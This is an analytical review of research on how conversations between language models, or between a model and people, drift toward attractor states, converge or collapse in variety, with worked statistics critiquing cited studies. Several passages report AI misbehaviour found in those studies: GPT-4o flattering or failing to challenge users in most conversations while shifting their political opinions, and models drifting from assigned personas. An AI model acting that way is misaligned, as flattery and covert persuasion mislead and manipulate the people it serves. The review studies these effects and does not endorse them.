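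A straight-line fit can also miss a second attractor. For the two Llama 3 models, the final positivity scores formed two separate peaks. If each text goes to the peak nearer its starting value, the fitted line is steep, and two strong attractors look like one weak one. The estimated position of that one attractor may lie between the peaks, where few texts end up. Plotting the endpoints would show both peaks, and comparing the five seeds for each text could show whether the starting text or chance decides between them.

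Many starting points can also lead to a limited set of endpoints. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly turned text into an image and back into text. The 700 runs, at seven temperature settings, converged to 12 dominant visual motifs. But *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* reports that repeated rewriting can either increase or reduce the diversity of texts, depending partly on the temperature and the first sentence.

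### Convergence to a prior

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives a theorem about where such chains should end. The paper models how a language changes as each generation learns it from the one before. Each learner observes some data, such as a set of sentences, infers a hypothesis about the language that produced them, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner.

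Each learner starts with the same prior, the probability P(h) of every hypothesis h before seeing any data. The prior stands for everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, not just inborn preferences. After seeing data d, the learner updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h) / P(d)

The learner then picks a hypothesis at random with these updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h approaches P(h), whatever data the first learner saw.

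The main step of the proof shows that the prior stays the same from one learner to the next. Suppose that at some point in the chain each hypothesis h has its prior probability P(h). Data d then appear with probability P(d), and the next learner adopts h with probability P(h|d) after seeing them. Multiplying the two gives P(d|h)P(h), and adding over all possible data gives P(h), because the probabilities P(d|h) add up to 1. A standard result on Markov chains then guarantees that the chain approaches the prior from any start, provided every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period.

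Suppose hypothesis A has a prior of 80 percent and hypothesis B has a prior of 20 percent. Each learner passes on one message, which matches the learner's hypothesis 90 percent of the time. If the first learner holds B, the chance that a later learner holds A is 37 percent after one step, 57 percent after two, 77 percent after five and 80 percent after ten. The gap to 80 percent is multiplied by 0.53 at each step, so the probability follows the mean-reverting recurrence with φ = 0.53. If messages match 99 percent of the time, the chance still approaches 80 percent, but φ rises to 0.94 and the chance is only 37 percent after ten steps.

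The probabilities converge, although each chain keeps switching between A and B forever. At any moment, about a fifth of all chains hold B. If the prior is broad, the chains remain far apart even after their distribution has converged. Convergence is supported when different starts lead to the same distribution of endpoints, whether wide or narrow.

The result also depends on the learners choosing at random. If they always picked the more probable hypothesis, half the chains in the example would end up at A and half at B. If messages matched only 75 percent of the time, these learners would pick A whatever they saw. Griffiths and Kalish show that for such learners the outcome depends on both the prior and the amount of information passed along.

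Researchers later used the theorem to study language models. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) applied it to BERT, an early language model. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied it to GPT-4, running 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. In one task, GPT-4 predicted a man's lifespan from his current age. A computer then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan to use in the next prompt. The chains took an estimated 1 to 11 steps to converge, depending on the task, and Zhu and Griffiths took the final answers as GPT-4's prior.

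*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) followed language models for ten generations with five seeds. The divergence between the seeds' output distributions fell from 0.042 to 0.019, which the paper interprets as convergence to a shared prior. But the five runs were already close at the start. Their agreement shows that the endpoint is reproducible, but testing whether it is a prior would require starting the runs from clearly different languages.

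Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that a language model has a prior in the human sense. They define the attractor as the level at which the fitted line's output equals its input, so it describes one measured property of the text rather than what a model believes.

Ordinary conversations also break the theorem's assumption that each learner sees only the latest data, because both speakers see the whole transcript. If ideal learners of the same kind could see all earlier data, they would gradually settle on whatever the first turns suggested, and runs with different seeds would settle in different places. The classic illustration is an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls always settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

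### Endpoints without a pull

One of Zhu and Griffiths's tasks shows how a chain can reach a striking endpoint without being drawn there. GPT-4 was told how many of 10 coin flips came up heads and predicted the number in 100 more. The computer then simulated 10 new flips, using the predicted share of heads as the probability of heads. Over 12 steps, most chains moved close to all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as reflecting GPT-4's prior and note that people show the same pattern.

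Cui and Yu (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*. Suppose the model just repeats the proportion it was given, so that 6 heads in 10 becomes 60 in 100. The next 10 flips will then have 6 heads on average, but the number varies by chance, and the model repeats that too. The number of heads wanders with no preferred direction until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. The product of the shares of heads and tails, which is zero at both extremes, falls by an average of 10 percent per step. All the chains end at an extreme, although the model has no belief about biased coins.

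Under this explanation, the average number of heads never changes, so a chain that starts with 3 heads in 10 has a 30 percent chance of ending at all heads, and one that starts with 7 has a 70 percent chance. Under convergence to a prior, the chance would be the same for both.

Cui and Yu ran the coin task from different starting numbers on six models. GPT-4o mini's endpoints depended on the start and matched the predicted percentages. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, each model's distribution of endpoints was the same from every start, and none was concentrated at the extremes. The two Claude models' distributions were centred on a fair coin.

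GPT-4o is the hardest case, because its chains ended at all heads from every start. In a comparison of different openings, this looks like a strong pull. Cui and Yu traced it to a small quirk: the model avoids predicting zero heads. That removes one of the two absorbing states, so every chain eventually ends in the other. Gemma 2 2B had the opposite quirk. Such quirks can't be detected from the endpoints alone, only by looking at how the model responds near each extreme. For conversations, the equivalent is to check whether runs were already moving toward the common endpoint before they reached it.

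The coin task also shows a weakness in the usual test for convergence. Zhu and Griffiths list the task as converging after one step, yet describe the chains as shifting gradually toward the extremes. For another task, they tested convergence with the Mann–Whitney test, which mainly detects whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. If they also used it for the coin task, it could easily have missed values that spread equally in both directions. Comparing the spread as well as the average would have caught the change.

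### Clusters without a time course

Several studies look for attractors by sorting endpoints into clusters. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) took the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection of chats, gave each one to DeepSeek V3, and ended by asking the model to "deeply feel into" the part of itself that was "most alive right now". Bricknell then turned the replies into embeddings, reduced these to 50 dimensions, and applied four methods for choosing the number of clusters. All four gave five clusters, which Bricknell tentatively interprets as attractors.

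Agreement among the four methods is some evidence that the replies fall into groups, though all four used the same reduced data. Because each conversation was measured only once, at the end, the results do not show whether the model's state approached a cluster, stayed in it or would return to it. A model with no dynamics could produce the same five clusters if the 1,000 conversations happened to contain five broad kinds of text.

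The contents of the clusters suggest that different inputs led to different outputs. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and Bricknell attributes a "sensual / embodied" cluster to them. Another cluster was for languages other than English. A simple statistical model could also predict the cluster from the conversation's embedding, with an average kappa of 0.505, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Bricknell sees this as a promising way to screen prompts, but it also suggests that the outputs depended on the inputs, whereas convergence would make the input matter less over time.

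The final prompt may also cause some of the grouping. A commenter on the post suggested repeating the experiment with a very different question, such as asking the model to describe its current processing state. If the clusters disappeared, that would suggest they depend on how the question was worded. Researchers could test for attraction by asking the question at several points in each conversation, using a separate copy of the conversation each time so that the answer does not enter the transcript. If conversations that begin in different clusters later give similar answers, that would be evidence of convergence. If they stay in the clusters where they began, the clusters probably just sort the conversations by subject.

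## Feedback: whether a model's own output drives the drift

Self-reinforcement makes small differences larger, so convergence alone is not evidence of it. But the logistic example showed that a self-reinforcing process can still converge. Reading the transcript doesn't help much, because if message 12 is more spiritual than message 11, the model may have built on message 11 or may have been moving that way anyway. To find out which, a researcher has to change what the model reads and compare what it writes next.

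### Three explanations of the bliss state

In June 2025, Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, published on Astral Codex Ten, proposed that a small bias compounds as two instances of Claude answer each other. It compares their conversations to asking ChatGPT to reproduce an image, then to reproduce the copy, and so on. Each copy is slightly distorted, and after many copies the people in the picture have become racial caricatures, which Alexander attributes to a slight bias toward portraying minorities. Claude would similarly lean slightly toward spiritual talk, because training made it friendly, compassionate and curious, and the character it simulates has other traits that tend to go with those. The bias is undetectable in an answer about flatworm genetics, but it builds up when nothing outside the exchange interrupts it.

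This account covers both a steady push and self-reinforcement, which would move a conversation by different amounts. Suppose each message adds 0.1 percent of the distance to the bliss state. Without growth, 30 turns would cover 3 percent of the distance. Covering all of it in 30 turns would also require the accumulated displacement to grow by about 19 percent per turn. So either displacements grow, or the bias in an open-ended conversation is far larger than the bias in an answer about flatworms. Sampling many first replies to the opening prompt would measure that initial bias.

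A conversation could enter an absorbing state by chance, without any property growing first. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* makes a related argument, treating the conversation as a hidden Markov model. Each speaker has an unobserved position that depends on its previous position and the partner's last message. In this account, every turn raises some property, such as simplicity, self-reference, confidence or resistance to contradiction, until it reaches a maximum. Resistance to contradiction would explain why conversations stay there, since a claim like "everything is one" leaves neither speaker anything to dispute. A rise at every turn would make the approach gradual, whereas entry by pure chance would not. The distinct phases that Bowman and Fish described in Claude Opus 4 fit the gradual account better.

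Another possible explanation in the post is that models prefer bliss. One commenter cites Claude's favorable comments on the transcripts, and someone replies that describing a state as joyous is different from steering toward it. A preference would pull toward a fixed level, so this explanation makes largely the same predictions as the next one.

That explanation is that the model returns to its default style once outside input stops. It assumes that a model has such a style, and that instructions or a human partner keep it away from that style only while their influence lasts. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes earlier findings consistent with this. Models drifted from an assigned persona within eight rounds, perhaps because the instructions made up a shrinking share of the text, and eventually went back to their default response patterns. The Claude Opus 4 conversations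 are harder to explain this way. A prompt such as "You have complete freedom" does little to move the model away from its default, so its first reply should already be close to that default, yet the spiritual phase came later.

| Explanation | Next message after a neutral history | Effect of an early nudge | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding bias | Resembles an early turn | Grows | Nudges that fade |
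| Absorbing state | Resembles the turns before entry | None, unless it triggers entry | A gradual approach before entry |
| Return to default | Stays at the default | Fades | A neutral history that brings back the early style |

### Carryover and self-reinforcement

With two speakers, the recurrence needs two coefficients. Let a(t) and b(t) be the positions of the two speakers' messages in round t:

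a(t+1) = c + p·a(t) + q·b(t) + noise

b(t+1) = c + p·b(t) + q·a(t) + noise

Here p is the influence of a speaker's own last message on its next one, and q is the influence of the partner's. Adding the two equations shows that each round multiplies a displacement of the speakers' average position by p + q. Subtracting them shows that each round multiplies the gap between the speakers by p − q.

Self-reinforcement in self-play therefore requires p + q to be above 1. If the sum is between 0 and 1, earlier messages still influence later ones, but any displacement fades. This weaker influence is called carryover. Most experiments on conversation history test for carryover, but many reports describe the results in terms that suggest self-reinforcement.

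### Replacing or hiding the history

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how five models' past replies affected their final answers. In each conversation, a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece. The researchers then replayed the user's messages with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged", and the model wrote a new final answer. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

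Shorter input does not explain the improvement. In a subset of 264 conversations, the single word raised the score by 0.069, and repeating it to match the length of the original replies raised it by 0.068. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions but lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful code. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's scores by 0.149 on average.

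Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite all its later ones. In 63.7 percent of 237 conversations that had gone badly, at least one replacement improved the result. Part of this is probably chance, because each conversation had about six attempts and started from a poor result. Even at temperature 0, only 43 of 60 selected replacements had the same type of effect in three runs. Rerunning the conversations with their history unchanged would give a baseline for chance improvement. The size of the effect was almost unrelated to the reply's distance from the end (a correlation of −0.005), so the data show no sign that a reply's influence generally fades or grows over later turns.

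The same method would work for drift, with position in embedding space replacing the task score. But because the user's messages stay fixed, the method measures only p. In self-play, a changed message also changes the partner's answer, which then affects the first speaker. After replacing the history, a researcher should therefore run the conversation twice, once with the partner's recorded messages and once with a live partner.

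Summaries offer a way to separate wording from content. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced the model's side of real chats with one-sentence summaries. The quality of the next reply often matched or exceeded that with the full history, and the median reply was about 25 percent shorter. They found that errors and stylistic habits spread from one reply to the next, which they call "context pollution". In one example, a setting from an earlier piece of code reappeared in a new program where it caused a bug. If summaries also slowed the drift in self-play, this would suggest that wording carries much of it. In their main experiments, however, the replies in the history came from existing datasets, so the results concern any text in the assistant's role. (An additional experiment did use each model's own replies.)

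Neutral replacements can have effects of their own. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that play a controller in recorded dialogues. Under one overly detailed prompt, a bare acknowledgment made another more likely, and the model's messages became less similar to the real controller's within the first ten turns and never recovered. When the history contained the real controller's messages instead of the model's own, similarity stayed flat for all 36 turns. Under lighter prompts, the two histories gave indistinguishable results.

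This is a problem for tests of the bliss state, whose last phase consists of nearly blank messages, because a history full of "Acknowledged" could push the model toward the endpoint under study. Ordinary messages from an early turn would be a safer replacement. Conversations avoid another problem that *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) raises for agents that act on files or websites, where a mistake can persist after someone removes it from the transcript.

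### Varying the size of the nudge

An on-off comparison shows that history matters, but not whether its effect grows with the share of errors in it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task in which the model kept a running sum. The prompt listed words with a number for each, and every turn named a word whose number the model had to add. The researchers wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

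Accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. The error-free history controls for length, and with it the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100. They still made more mistakes when the history contained more errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain the difference.

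An error rate that rises through feedback can still level off. Suppose the rate is 5 percent with a clean history and rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point of past errors. The rate then settles at 10 percent, which equals 5 percent plus half of itself and is double the rate without feedback. The rate would move away from a starting level only if each percentage point of past errors added more than one percentage point of new ones. If each point added exactly one, and a clean history produced no errors, the process would be the urn with red and blue balls described earlier, in which the final share of each color is random.

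In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared actions that agents chose in identical states and found that the agents imitated their own past replies more when given a longer history.

In self-play, a researcher could rewrite one early message to be slightly more spiritual, make a second version with twice the change, and continue the original and both rewrites with many seeds. If p + q is 1.1, a nudge of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten turns. With noise of 0.5 per turn, the spread among runs is also 2.6 by then, so it would take about 40 runs of each version to distinguish this growth from a nudge that stays at 1. If growth is proportional, doubling the nudge should double the later gap from the original. An absorbing state would instead split the runs into those that entered it and those that the nudge did not affect.

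### Swapping the partner

Mixed-play shows how far one model moves another. Ko and Geiping used the same 20 debate topics as in self-play and first measured contraction, which is how much closer two models' endpoints are in a shared debate than in their separate self-play debates. Contraction averaged 23.6 percent over 17 pairings, ranging from −1.3 percent for Grok 4.1 paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 68.0 percent for GPT-4o mini paired with GPT-4.1 nano.

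This figure is hard to interpret because the last messages of a shared debate are about the same subtopic, which makes them more similar even if neither model has adopted the other's manner. Subtracting the topic average does not remove the effect of a shared subtopic, such as elephants in one debate about zoos. Comparing two instances from the same self-play debate with two from different debates on that topic would show the size of this effect.

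Random variation, by contrast, makes the measured contraction smaller than the real one, because noise does not contract. If noise accounts for half of the squared distance between two endpoints, halving the real gap reduces the measured distance by only 21 percent. When Ko and Geiping averaged the endpoints over topics first, contraction rose to 44.0 percent. They consider this figure too high because averaging hides differences within topics, but averaging also removes noise.

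Contraction is also weak evidence about whether drift is self-reinforcing. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, each round reduces the gap between the speakers to a fifth of its size and a displacement of their average position to 80 percent of its size. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, each round reduces the gap to a tenth, but a displacement of the average grows by 10 percent. Both pairs would appear to be reaching a consensus, but only the first would settle.

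The traits of the messages provide more concrete evidence of influence. In self-play, Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself more than any other model did, and other models did this more when paired with Claude than in their own self-play. In a debate about banning cell phones, Claude asked whether the two had really tested their consensus. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and then made similar comments itself. A model that always returned to its own default would not change with its partner like this.

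A model can also drift without reading its own text. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on transcripts of long programming sessions, using neutral filler text as the control. Some models drifted substantially after reading another model's transcript. The benchmark does not show how they would respond to their own transcripts.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) concludes that how close a model is to its usual assistant character depends mainly on the latest user message and less on how close it was before. The researchers measured this closeness from the model's internal activations in conversations with simulated users. The models stayed close when discussing code or editing but moved away in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The text of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in closeness, but only 10 percent of the variance in the change in closeness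 since the previous reply.

In the two-speaker recurrence, this would mean a large q and a small p. The regressions don't separate p and q, though, because the user's message is a response to the model's previous reply. The 15,000 messages also cover four kinds of conversation, and a question about code predicts a different position than a confession of grief does, whatever came before. A better test would include the model's previous position and the user's message in the same regression.

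### Why the pull is positive without influence

Ko and Geiping's second measure is the pull toward the partner. Let s(A) and s(B) be the two models' self-play endpoints on a topic, and m the endpoint of model A when it debates B. The pull on A is

[(m − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A))] / |s(B) − s(A)|²

The dot stands for the dot product, and the formula measures how far A has moved along the line from its own self-play endpoint to B's. A value of 0 means no movement along that line, and 1 means A has moved its full length. The average pull was lowest for Claude Haiku, at 0.266, and highest for GPT-4.1 nano, at 0.665. Claude Haiku debated five other models, but GPT-4.1 nano debated only GPT-4o mini.

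These values would be positive even if the models ignored each other. In that case, m and s(A) are two independent draws around the same centre. Call their random errors e′ and e, call B's error f, and let D be the vector from A's centre to B's, with length d. The numerator is then

(e′ − e) · (D + f − e)

Averaging removes every product of independent terms and leaves only e · e, whose average is the noise w (the mean squared length of an error). The denominator averages d² + 2w, because both self-play endpoints contain noise. The expected pull is therefore about

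w / (d² + 2w)

This happens because the same error enters both terms. If A's self-play endpoint lands unusually far from B by chance, a fresh draw tends to be closer to B, and the formula counts the difference as movement toward B. Even when B has no influence on A, the formula gives a pull of 0.25 if d² equals 2w, and 0.5 if the centres coincide.

If there is a real pull, the noise moves its estimate toward one half. The seven models' published averages have a mean of 0.48, so noise may have contributed a lot to them. Ko and Geiping point out that nearly all endpoints had a pull between 0 and 1. Noise alone would also produce this result in a space with many dimensions, where chance pulls vary little around their average. Ko and Geiping's confidence intervals, which come from resampling the observed endpoints, do not correct the bias toward one half.

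Calculating the bias exactly requires knowing how much a model's endpoint varies when the same debate is rerun, but the endpoint's spread across topics sets an upper limit. For two models with unequal noise, the formula becomes w(A) / (d² + w(A) + w(B)). If all the spread were noise, this would be at most 1 divided by the separation score from the previous section. The limit for GPT-4.1 nano is 0.55, which is most of its measured pull of 0.665. The limit for Claude Haiku is 0.43, which is above its measured pull, so the limit is probably loose.

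A second set of self-play runs would remove the bias. One set would give the starting point for measuring A's movement, and the other would give the line toward B. Their errors are independent, so the numerator averages zero if B doesn't influence A. The denominator also needs correcting, because its extra 2w makes real pulls look too small. It can be replaced with the dot product of the lines from the two sets, which averages d². It's best to average the numerator and denominator over topics before dividing, since the denominator may be close to zero for some topics. Ko and Geiping already repeated selected self-play debates with three seeds, so they could start with those.

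The dominance score is less biased. It is the pull on B minus the pull on A, so the biases in the two pulls cancel if the models are equally noisy. Otherwise, the remaining bias is (w(B) − w(A)) / (d² + w(A) + w(B)), which makes the noisier model look more compliant.

Claude Haiku had dominance scores of 0.484 over Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.507 over GPT-4o mini. Its endpoints are about four times as spread out as Gemini's and twice as spread out as GPT-4o mini's. If its noise is also larger, the bias lowers its scores, and its real dominance is greater. GPT-4.1 nano's partner had a dominance score of 0.364 over it, but GPT-4.1 nano's endpoints are 2.7 times as spread out as its partner's, so noise could account for as much as 0.35 of that score. The strong contraction between the two still suggests that they influenced each other, but it is unclear which moved more. Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5 are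 the only models listed together in both orders, and the results agree, with Qwen dominant by 0.227 and 0.264.

### From repeated sentences to repeated behavior

The clearest self-reinforcement occurs on a much smaller scale, when a model repeats whole sentences. *Learning to Break the Loop* studied this in a model with 750 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. When a sentence appeared a second time, the model assigned more than 90 percent of its words a higher probability than it had the first time. Even strings of random words showed the effect. It was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability, including those it writes when it always picks the most probable word. A model's own output is therefore especially likely to start a loop. Random sampling reduces the risk by producing less probable sentences and by sometimes breaking off a repetition.

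Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, looked for a similar effect in behavior. They gave three open models sequences of questions and recorded whether each answer contained a hallucination (a false statement), a refusal, or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They modelled each behavior as a two-state Markov chain. Their measure, the trace, is the probability that a behavior continues once present plus the probability that it stays absent once absent. The trace would be 1 if the previous answer made no difference, and it averaged 1.31. The researchers describe models as geometrically "trapped" by their history.

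Subtracting 1 from the trace gives the φ of the original recurrence. In one refusal dataset, for example, a refusal followed another refusal 90 percent of the time and followed a compliant answer 33 percent of the time, so φ is 0.57. About a fifth of that difference would remain after three answers, compared with 3 percent at the average φ of 0.31. At either value, carryover fades quickly and does not trap a conversation for long.

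The carryover may also be partly an effect of the questions. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and two similar harmful requests are likely to get two refusals even if the first answer has no influence on the second. When they shuffled the questions, the carryover largely disappeared. They attribute this to the loss of a coherent topic, but shuffling would also remove the carryover if the similarity of the questions had caused it. In a better-controlled test with Llama 3.1 8B, they compared answers to the same question after different preceding behavior. The trace was between 1.03 and 1.20, for an average φ of about 0.10.

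A behavior was also more likely to continue after a longer run. The last answer had the largest effect, and the second and third to last had smaller ones. This could be a sign of self-reinforcement, but a conversation with three refusals in a row probably also contains more harmful requests than one with a single refusal, and those requests could explain the pattern. Writing the earlier answers by hand, as researchers did for sentences, would avoid this problem.

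### When the partner is a person

A human partner brings in outside input at every turn, and the human's views can also change in response to the model. *The AI's Poker Face* reports an experiment with 616 people in the United Kingdom. Participants in three of the four groups each spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model was told to hold one view, the other, or neither. The control group recorded their views without talking to a model.

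Compared with the control group, opinions moved toward the model's assigned view, by 0.96 points on a scale of 0 to 10 when that view was "not far enough" and by 0.38 when it was "too far". When the model had no assigned view, it still shifted opinions by 0.37 toward "not far enough".

The people who disagreed most with the model tended to move the most. In the control group, two people who were one point apart before the recording were, on average, 1.02 points apart afterwards. After a conversation with a model that argued "not far enough", the gap was only 0.77 points. So that conversation acted like a pull toward the model's view, the opposite of a loop in which people become more extreme the further they already lean. People at the end of the scale had no room to move further, but the results stayed largely the same without participants who held extreme opinions.

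The model flattered the user or avoided challenging them in 87 to 98 percent of conversations, depending on the group. This sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change, but so few conversations lacked it that an association would have been hard to find. The embedding analysis showed people moving more than the model, but this is also weak evidence about feedback because the model was instructed to keep to its view in two of the three groups. The researchers asked about opinions only before and after the conversation. Asking halfway through as well would show whether the shift came early or built up over the turns, though repeating the question might anchor people to their first answer.

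## Entropy collapse: repetition, cycles and shrinking variety

Without outside input, long conversations often become repetitive. Researchers call a sustained fall in variety "entropy collapse". Variety can mean several different things, and it can shrink without feedback, though many researchers take entropy collapse as a sign that a conversation reinforces itself.

### Three measures of variety

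Word entropy measures how evenly a message is spread over different words. If p(w) is the share of the message's words that are the word w, then

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

A message of eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits. If four of the eight words are "yes" and the other four are "peace", the entropy is 1 bit. Word order and meaning don't affect the entropy.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a particular language model. For a text of n tokens,

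perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | everything before it))

If the model gives one token a probability of 50 percent and the next 12.5 percent, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. The minimum is 1, for a text that the model predicts with certainty. Word entropy can be high when perplexity is low, as with an exact copy of a long, varied paragraph. The copy's perplexity can be close to 1 if the original is in the model's input.

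The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different messages a set contains. To compute it, researchers put the cosine similarities of all pairs of messages in a matrix, divide the matrix by the number of messages, and find its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). For two messages with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated messages score 2, two identical ones score 1, and two with a similarity of 0.8 score 1.38.

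### Correcting for length

A message of n words cannot have a word entropy above log₂ n bits, so entropy falls just because messages get shorter. Suppose a speaker picks every word at random from the same 1,000 words. Their 200-word messages average about 7.5 bits of entropy, and their 10-word messages about 3.3 bits. Dividing by log₂ n overcorrects slightly, because a short message has fewer chances to repeat a word. The long messages then score 0.97 and the short ones almost exactly 1.

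A better method is to draw the same number of words from each message, calculate the entropy, and average over many draws. If late messages are nearly blank, as in the bliss state, a researcher can pool several before drawing. The Vendi score needs intact pieces of text instead of single words. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) drew ten blocks of 16 tokens from each third of a conversation and averaged the score over 200 draws.

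In the debates run by Ko and Geiping, word entropy fell steadily over the turns. They describe no correction for length, so shorter messages could explain some or all of the fall. Their other measure of wording, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that two messages share in the same order, gaps allowed, relative to the messages' length. Overlap between consecutive turns levelled off at 0.67 to 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, and rose from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude. Shorter messages would tend to overlap less by chance, so the wording probably did become more repetitive.

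### Wording, meaning and separate runs

A conversation can lose variety in its wording or its meaning, or it can become more like other runs. Each kind of collapse needs its own comparison.

| Kind of collapse | What to compare | What can be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| In wording | Words and phrases in early and late messages | Shorter messages |
| In meaning, within one run | The range of meanings in early and late parts of the run | Early and late samples of different lengths |
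| In meaning, across runs | The distance between runs at the same turn | Runs that never moved far from a shared opening |

In Ko and Geiping's debates, word overlap rose while similarity of meaning stayed flat or fell. Repeating stock phrases while adding new content could produce this pattern. The choice of measure may also contribute, since *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* notes that word-based measures miss paraphrases and embeddings can obscure small differences.

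A run can also get stuck in a pattern that no other run shares. In one of Kong and colleagues' experiments, three copies of Qwen 7B talked to each other while reinforcement learning rewarded them for moving away from earlier meanings. All three runs degenerated into different kinds of nonsense. One kept producing variants of "next step" in Chinese and English, while another kept returning to the word "mathematical". The runs had no shared attractor, and the average distance between them rose by 0.26 compared with untrained copies. A researcher who looked only at that distance would have reported more diversity, even though each run had collapsed.

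### Paraphrase loops with a two-step cycle

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each model received only the latest version. In each round, the researchers generated ten candidates and passed on the most probable one. The main experiments used 1,000 English and 400 Chinese sentences, and follow-up tests used 300 English paragraphs.

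Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, here scaled from 0 to 1. The periodicity score is 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two steps earlier. In English, six models scored between 0.60 (Llama 3 70B) and 0.86 (Qwen2.5 7B).

A high score does not prove a cycle, because a loop that had stopped changing would score 1. The better evidence is that each version resembled the one two steps back more than the one just before it. In a random walk, texts two steps apart would differ more than neighbours. In the first seven paraphrases of one published example, a paragraph praising Australia, the odd-numbered versions have "fair compensation" and "stunning" landscapes, and the even-numbered ones have "fair pay" and "breathtaking" landscapes.

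GPT-4o mini's periodicity on the paragraphs was 0.80, so versions two steps apart had an edit distance of only 0.20, compared with 0.68 between a direct paraphrase and its source. The 0.68 baseline probably exaggerates the contrast. After the first round the models mostly replaced words with synonyms, so even neighbouring versions presumably differed by less than that.

The instruction to paraphrase can explain the two-step cycle. If a model strongly favors two phrasings of a sentence and must not return its input, it will alternate between them. Wang and colleagues also gave the model the latest two versions and required a new one that differed from both. A three-step cycle appeared, as this explanation predicts.

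Perplexity fell quickly and then levelled off. For GPT-4o mini on the paragraphs, the published value is 1.19, which corresponds to a typical probability of 84 percent per token. It also became easier to predict each version from the one after it. The Vendi score of the candidates at each step fell along with perplexity, so the model had fewer distinct ways to continue.

Choosing the most probable candidate contributes to this result. Suppose one paraphrase has a 30 percent chance of being sampled and every other is less likely. It will appear in 97 percent of sets of ten independent samples, and the selection rule will choose it whenever it appears. This makes the loop almost deterministic, and deterministic loops have to end in a fixed text or a cycle. When Wang and colleagues picked a candidate at random instead, periodicity fell with little loss of meaning, so they recommend random selection.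 The published periodicity scores therefore overstate how cyclic an ordinary loop would be, although the cycle survived higher temperatures, varied prompts and alternating models.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to self-reinforcement. However, each model's input contained only one earlier version, so repetitions could not accumulate there. Perplexity also fell fastest at the start, whereas a self-reinforcing change would speed up before it slowed down. A simpler explanation is that human wording is unusual for the model, and each paraphrase moves the text toward wording the model is more likely to produce. Similarity to the original meaning dropped in the first round and then mostly held steady, so texts on different subjects presumably ended in different cycles.

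### A thousand rounds without a topic

Kong and colleagues ran much longer conversations, each among three copies of one model. The prompt set no topic or task and described "an infinite space with no constraints or rules". They ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The copies received recent messages and older ones retrieved from a database.

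The researchers combined the text of each block of ten rounds into one embedding. "Within-run diversity" is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between a block's embedding and the embedding of the run's first ten rounds. "Cross-run diversity" is the average distance between runs of the same model at the same point.

Within-run diversity measures distance from the start of the run and is zero by definition in the first ten rounds, so it cannot show variety shrinking. It rose and then levelled off, averaging 0.19 over the last 500 rounds with no detectable trend. This low level is still informative, because a random walk would eventually lose its resemblance to the start. Single messages on different topics were 0.68 apart on average, although combining ten rounds into one text also makes embeddings more alike.

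The Vendi score, a more direct test, fell from 0.716 in the first third of the messages to 0.696 in the last third. A score of 1 means that all ten sampled blocks are unrelated, so this is a drop from 7.2 to 7.0 effectively different blocks. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 0.003 to 0.038, so some narrowing is likely, but "collapse" may overstate it.

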